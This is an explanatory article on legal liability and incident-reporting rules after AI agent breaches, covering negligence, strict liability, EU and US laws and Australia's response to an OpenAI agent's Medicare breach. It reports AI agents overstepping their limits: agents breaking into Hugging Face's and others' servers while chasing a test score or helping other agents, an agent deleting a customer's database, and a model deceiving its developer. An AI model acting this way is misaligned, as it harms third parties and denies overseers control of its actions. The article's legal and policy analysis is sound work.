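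Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, suggests that the Act's clause on reckless damage might still cover a company that deliberately disables a model's safeguards while leaving the model connected to outside networks. However, the clause applies only if the access was intentional, even when the damage was reckless.

Law professor Ryan Calo doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He told AFP that a company would have to be at least reckless, which he described as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway (*When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, The Straits Times). Charging staff as conspirators would be no easier because, according to Just Security, prosecutors would have to show that the staff knowingly joined an agreement to break the law.

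British law may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the UK's Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990, and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a harmful system should be an offence.

### Proving that somebody was careless

In a civil negligence claim, the victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused foreseeable harm. The victim does not have to prove intent. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) describes negligence as the most likely basis for lawsuits against AI companies.

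More than one party may have been careless. Suppose a bakery asks an agent to compare flour prices, and the agent breaks into a supplier's server to read its price list. The model's developer may have trained it to get around obstacles without checking how far it would go. The bakery, as the operator, may have given it more access than it needed. If the break-in happened during a trial, the outside firm running the test may have left the agent connected to the internet by mistake. A court could divide the blame among them. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was the developer, operator and tester, so it is clear whom to sue, though it is still unclear whether OpenAI was at fault.

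Weil thinks Hugging Face's strongest argument would be that OpenAI acted unreasonably when it relaxed the models' safeguards. OpenAI could reply that it had to relax them to measure the models' capabilities. There is no settled standard of care for training or containing such a model, and the developer holds most of the evidence. But Weil wrote in July, before OpenAI published the warnings it had received in the weeks leading up to the attack. Those warnings help a claimant because they bear on what OpenAI could have foreseen.

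Calo expects the lack of precedent to help the first company that faces such a lawsuit, but says that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". Later defendants will find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the harm.

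A public interest law group sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September 2026, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and "straightforwardly violated California law" by failing to restrain them (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). Hugging Face had said in July that it would not take legal action for the time being. The court may therefore have to decide whether the group can sue over an attack on another company before it considers who is responsible for what an agent does.

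*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic, whose models breached three organisations, describes liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

### Liability without fault

Weil would prefer strict liability, like that for people who keep wild animals. The owner of a tiger pays for the injuries it causes, even if the cage was well built. Under such a rule, Hugging Face would not have to prove what a reasonable test environment looks like. The law professor Matthew Tokson told AFP that others favour a negligence test, which would spare a company that could not have prevented or foreseen the accident. Strict liability gives developers a reason to invest in safety even without an agreed standard. It might also discourage them from testing models without safeguards, although such tests can reveal dangerous abilities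 before release.

Legislators could instead treat an agent's misconduct like an employee's, making the company liable only for what the agent did as part of its job. In Weil's example, a nightclub is liable if its bouncer handles a customer too roughly at the door, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly pursuing the high score OpenAI had set as their goal, so OpenAI would probably be liable. However, some also aimed to help other agents, and it is less clear whether that was part of the job. A company would escape liability when its model pursued a goal that nobody had intended, which may be when the public most needs protection.

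Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a claimant has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. The directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, and data used for professional purposes is excluded. A company in Hugging Face's position would therefore have no claim under the directive, though someone whose family photos an agent deleted might. A research model that its developer never releases would probably fall outside the directive too.

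Contracts mainly help customers. The Replit customer whose database an agent deleted could seek compensation under their contract with Replit, though software contracts often cap what the supplier has to pay. Someone whose server is attacked by an agent usually has no contract with the agent's operator.

### What companies must report, and to whom

The main European and US rules place duties on different people. The table lists the duties most relevant to the risks of autonomous systems, as set out in the laws.

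| Law and date | Who must act | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting since 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, give details within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of a fix | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
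| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk, since 2 August 2025 | Developers, normally if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it, and report serious incidents without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 | Providers and users of AI in areas such as hiring | Make human oversight possible and assign competent people to it | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
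| California's SB 53, since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

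For large companies, the maximum EU fine is either a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher, so it grows with the business. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million under the AI Act, but only up to $1 million for a violation in California. Illinois also has a law on frontier developers.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires the maker of a flawed product to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in it. If an agent escapes through an unknown flaw in a network program, the program's maker may have to report it, but the company running the agent does not. The maker's duty is uncertain because the Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a "malicious actor" has used, and nobody has established whether an agent trying to pass a test is a malicious actor. Volunteers who give their software away outside any business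 are largely exempt.

Many incidents may also be too minor to be covered by the laws on AI developers. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe, except in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to people or property and disruption of critical infrastructure. If an agent copied a few private files, the incident might meet neither definition.

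The AI Act requires providers to make human overseers aware of automation bias, and overseers must be able to override or stop the system. These duties apply to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is used for, not on how independently it works. An ordinary coding agent with access to a company's servers would usually not qualify. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start only in August 2028.

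### Promises and investigations in the United States

In the White House accord of September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices without proving that anyone meant to break into a system. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and it also intends to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency wants to know whether the companies took reasonable precautions and whether they made misleading claims about safety. The subpoenas demand information and are not findings that either company broke the law. FTC chairman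 Andrew Ferguson suggested in September that developers should be liable if agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack somebody.

In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. He and Senator Chris Murphy have also introduced a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to "AI agent operators", according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). That article misdates another OpenAI breach, so its account of the bill needs confirmation.

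### A breach that Australia learned about 12 weeks later

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and emailed a public government inbox on 10 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records and apologised for the breach and its slow response.

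OpenAI may not have broken any law by waiting to report the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that reporting such breaches was currently voluntary and that they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is also unclear whether the breach itself was illegal. The police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

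In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident, including that it consider mandatory reports within a fixed time and a new offence of "failure to prevent". According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the offence would apply to a company whose model does harm if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors could then focus on the company's precautions and would not need to find anyone who intended the break-in. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because he believes the companies are too rich for fines to deter them.

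The government also plans a regulator that can impose significant penalties, and intends to introduce a bill in 2027. A parliamentary committee has since published 46 recommendations, which Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises. The committee wants independent evaluators to have "employee-like access" to AI laboratories. It also wants to stop regulators from using a company's mandatory incident report to penalise that company, though they could still investigate independently. This should make companies more willing to report, but it could make penalties harder to impose when the report contains the best evidence. None of these proposals is law yet.

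### Who has to tell the victim?

None of the laws in the table clearly requires a company to tell an outside organisation that its agent has broken in. California and New York require reports to the state, and the AI Act requires them to EU or national authorities. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to inform affected users, but only users of its own product. Data protection laws often require an organisation that loses personal data to tell the people concerned, but it can do so only if it knows it has been hacked. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models breached had not noticed, according to Mondaq.

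A notification deadline would help only after the company had discovered the breach. If OpenAI had been required to notify Australia within 72 hours of learning about the Medicare breach, the government would have known in August, about two months after it happened. To shorten that delay, a law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents.

In November, a UK House of Commons committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including inadequate routes to compensation and no requirement to report incidents and near misses. It also wants a regulator with the power to pause high-risk training and tests. The UK's AISI currently depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

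Even a well-designed duty would not reach every operator. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues that corporate liability does not cover agents with no owner. An owner who cannot be traced poses much the same problem. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only because OpenAI came forward. Someone running an open-weight model anonymously on a rented computer could stay silent.
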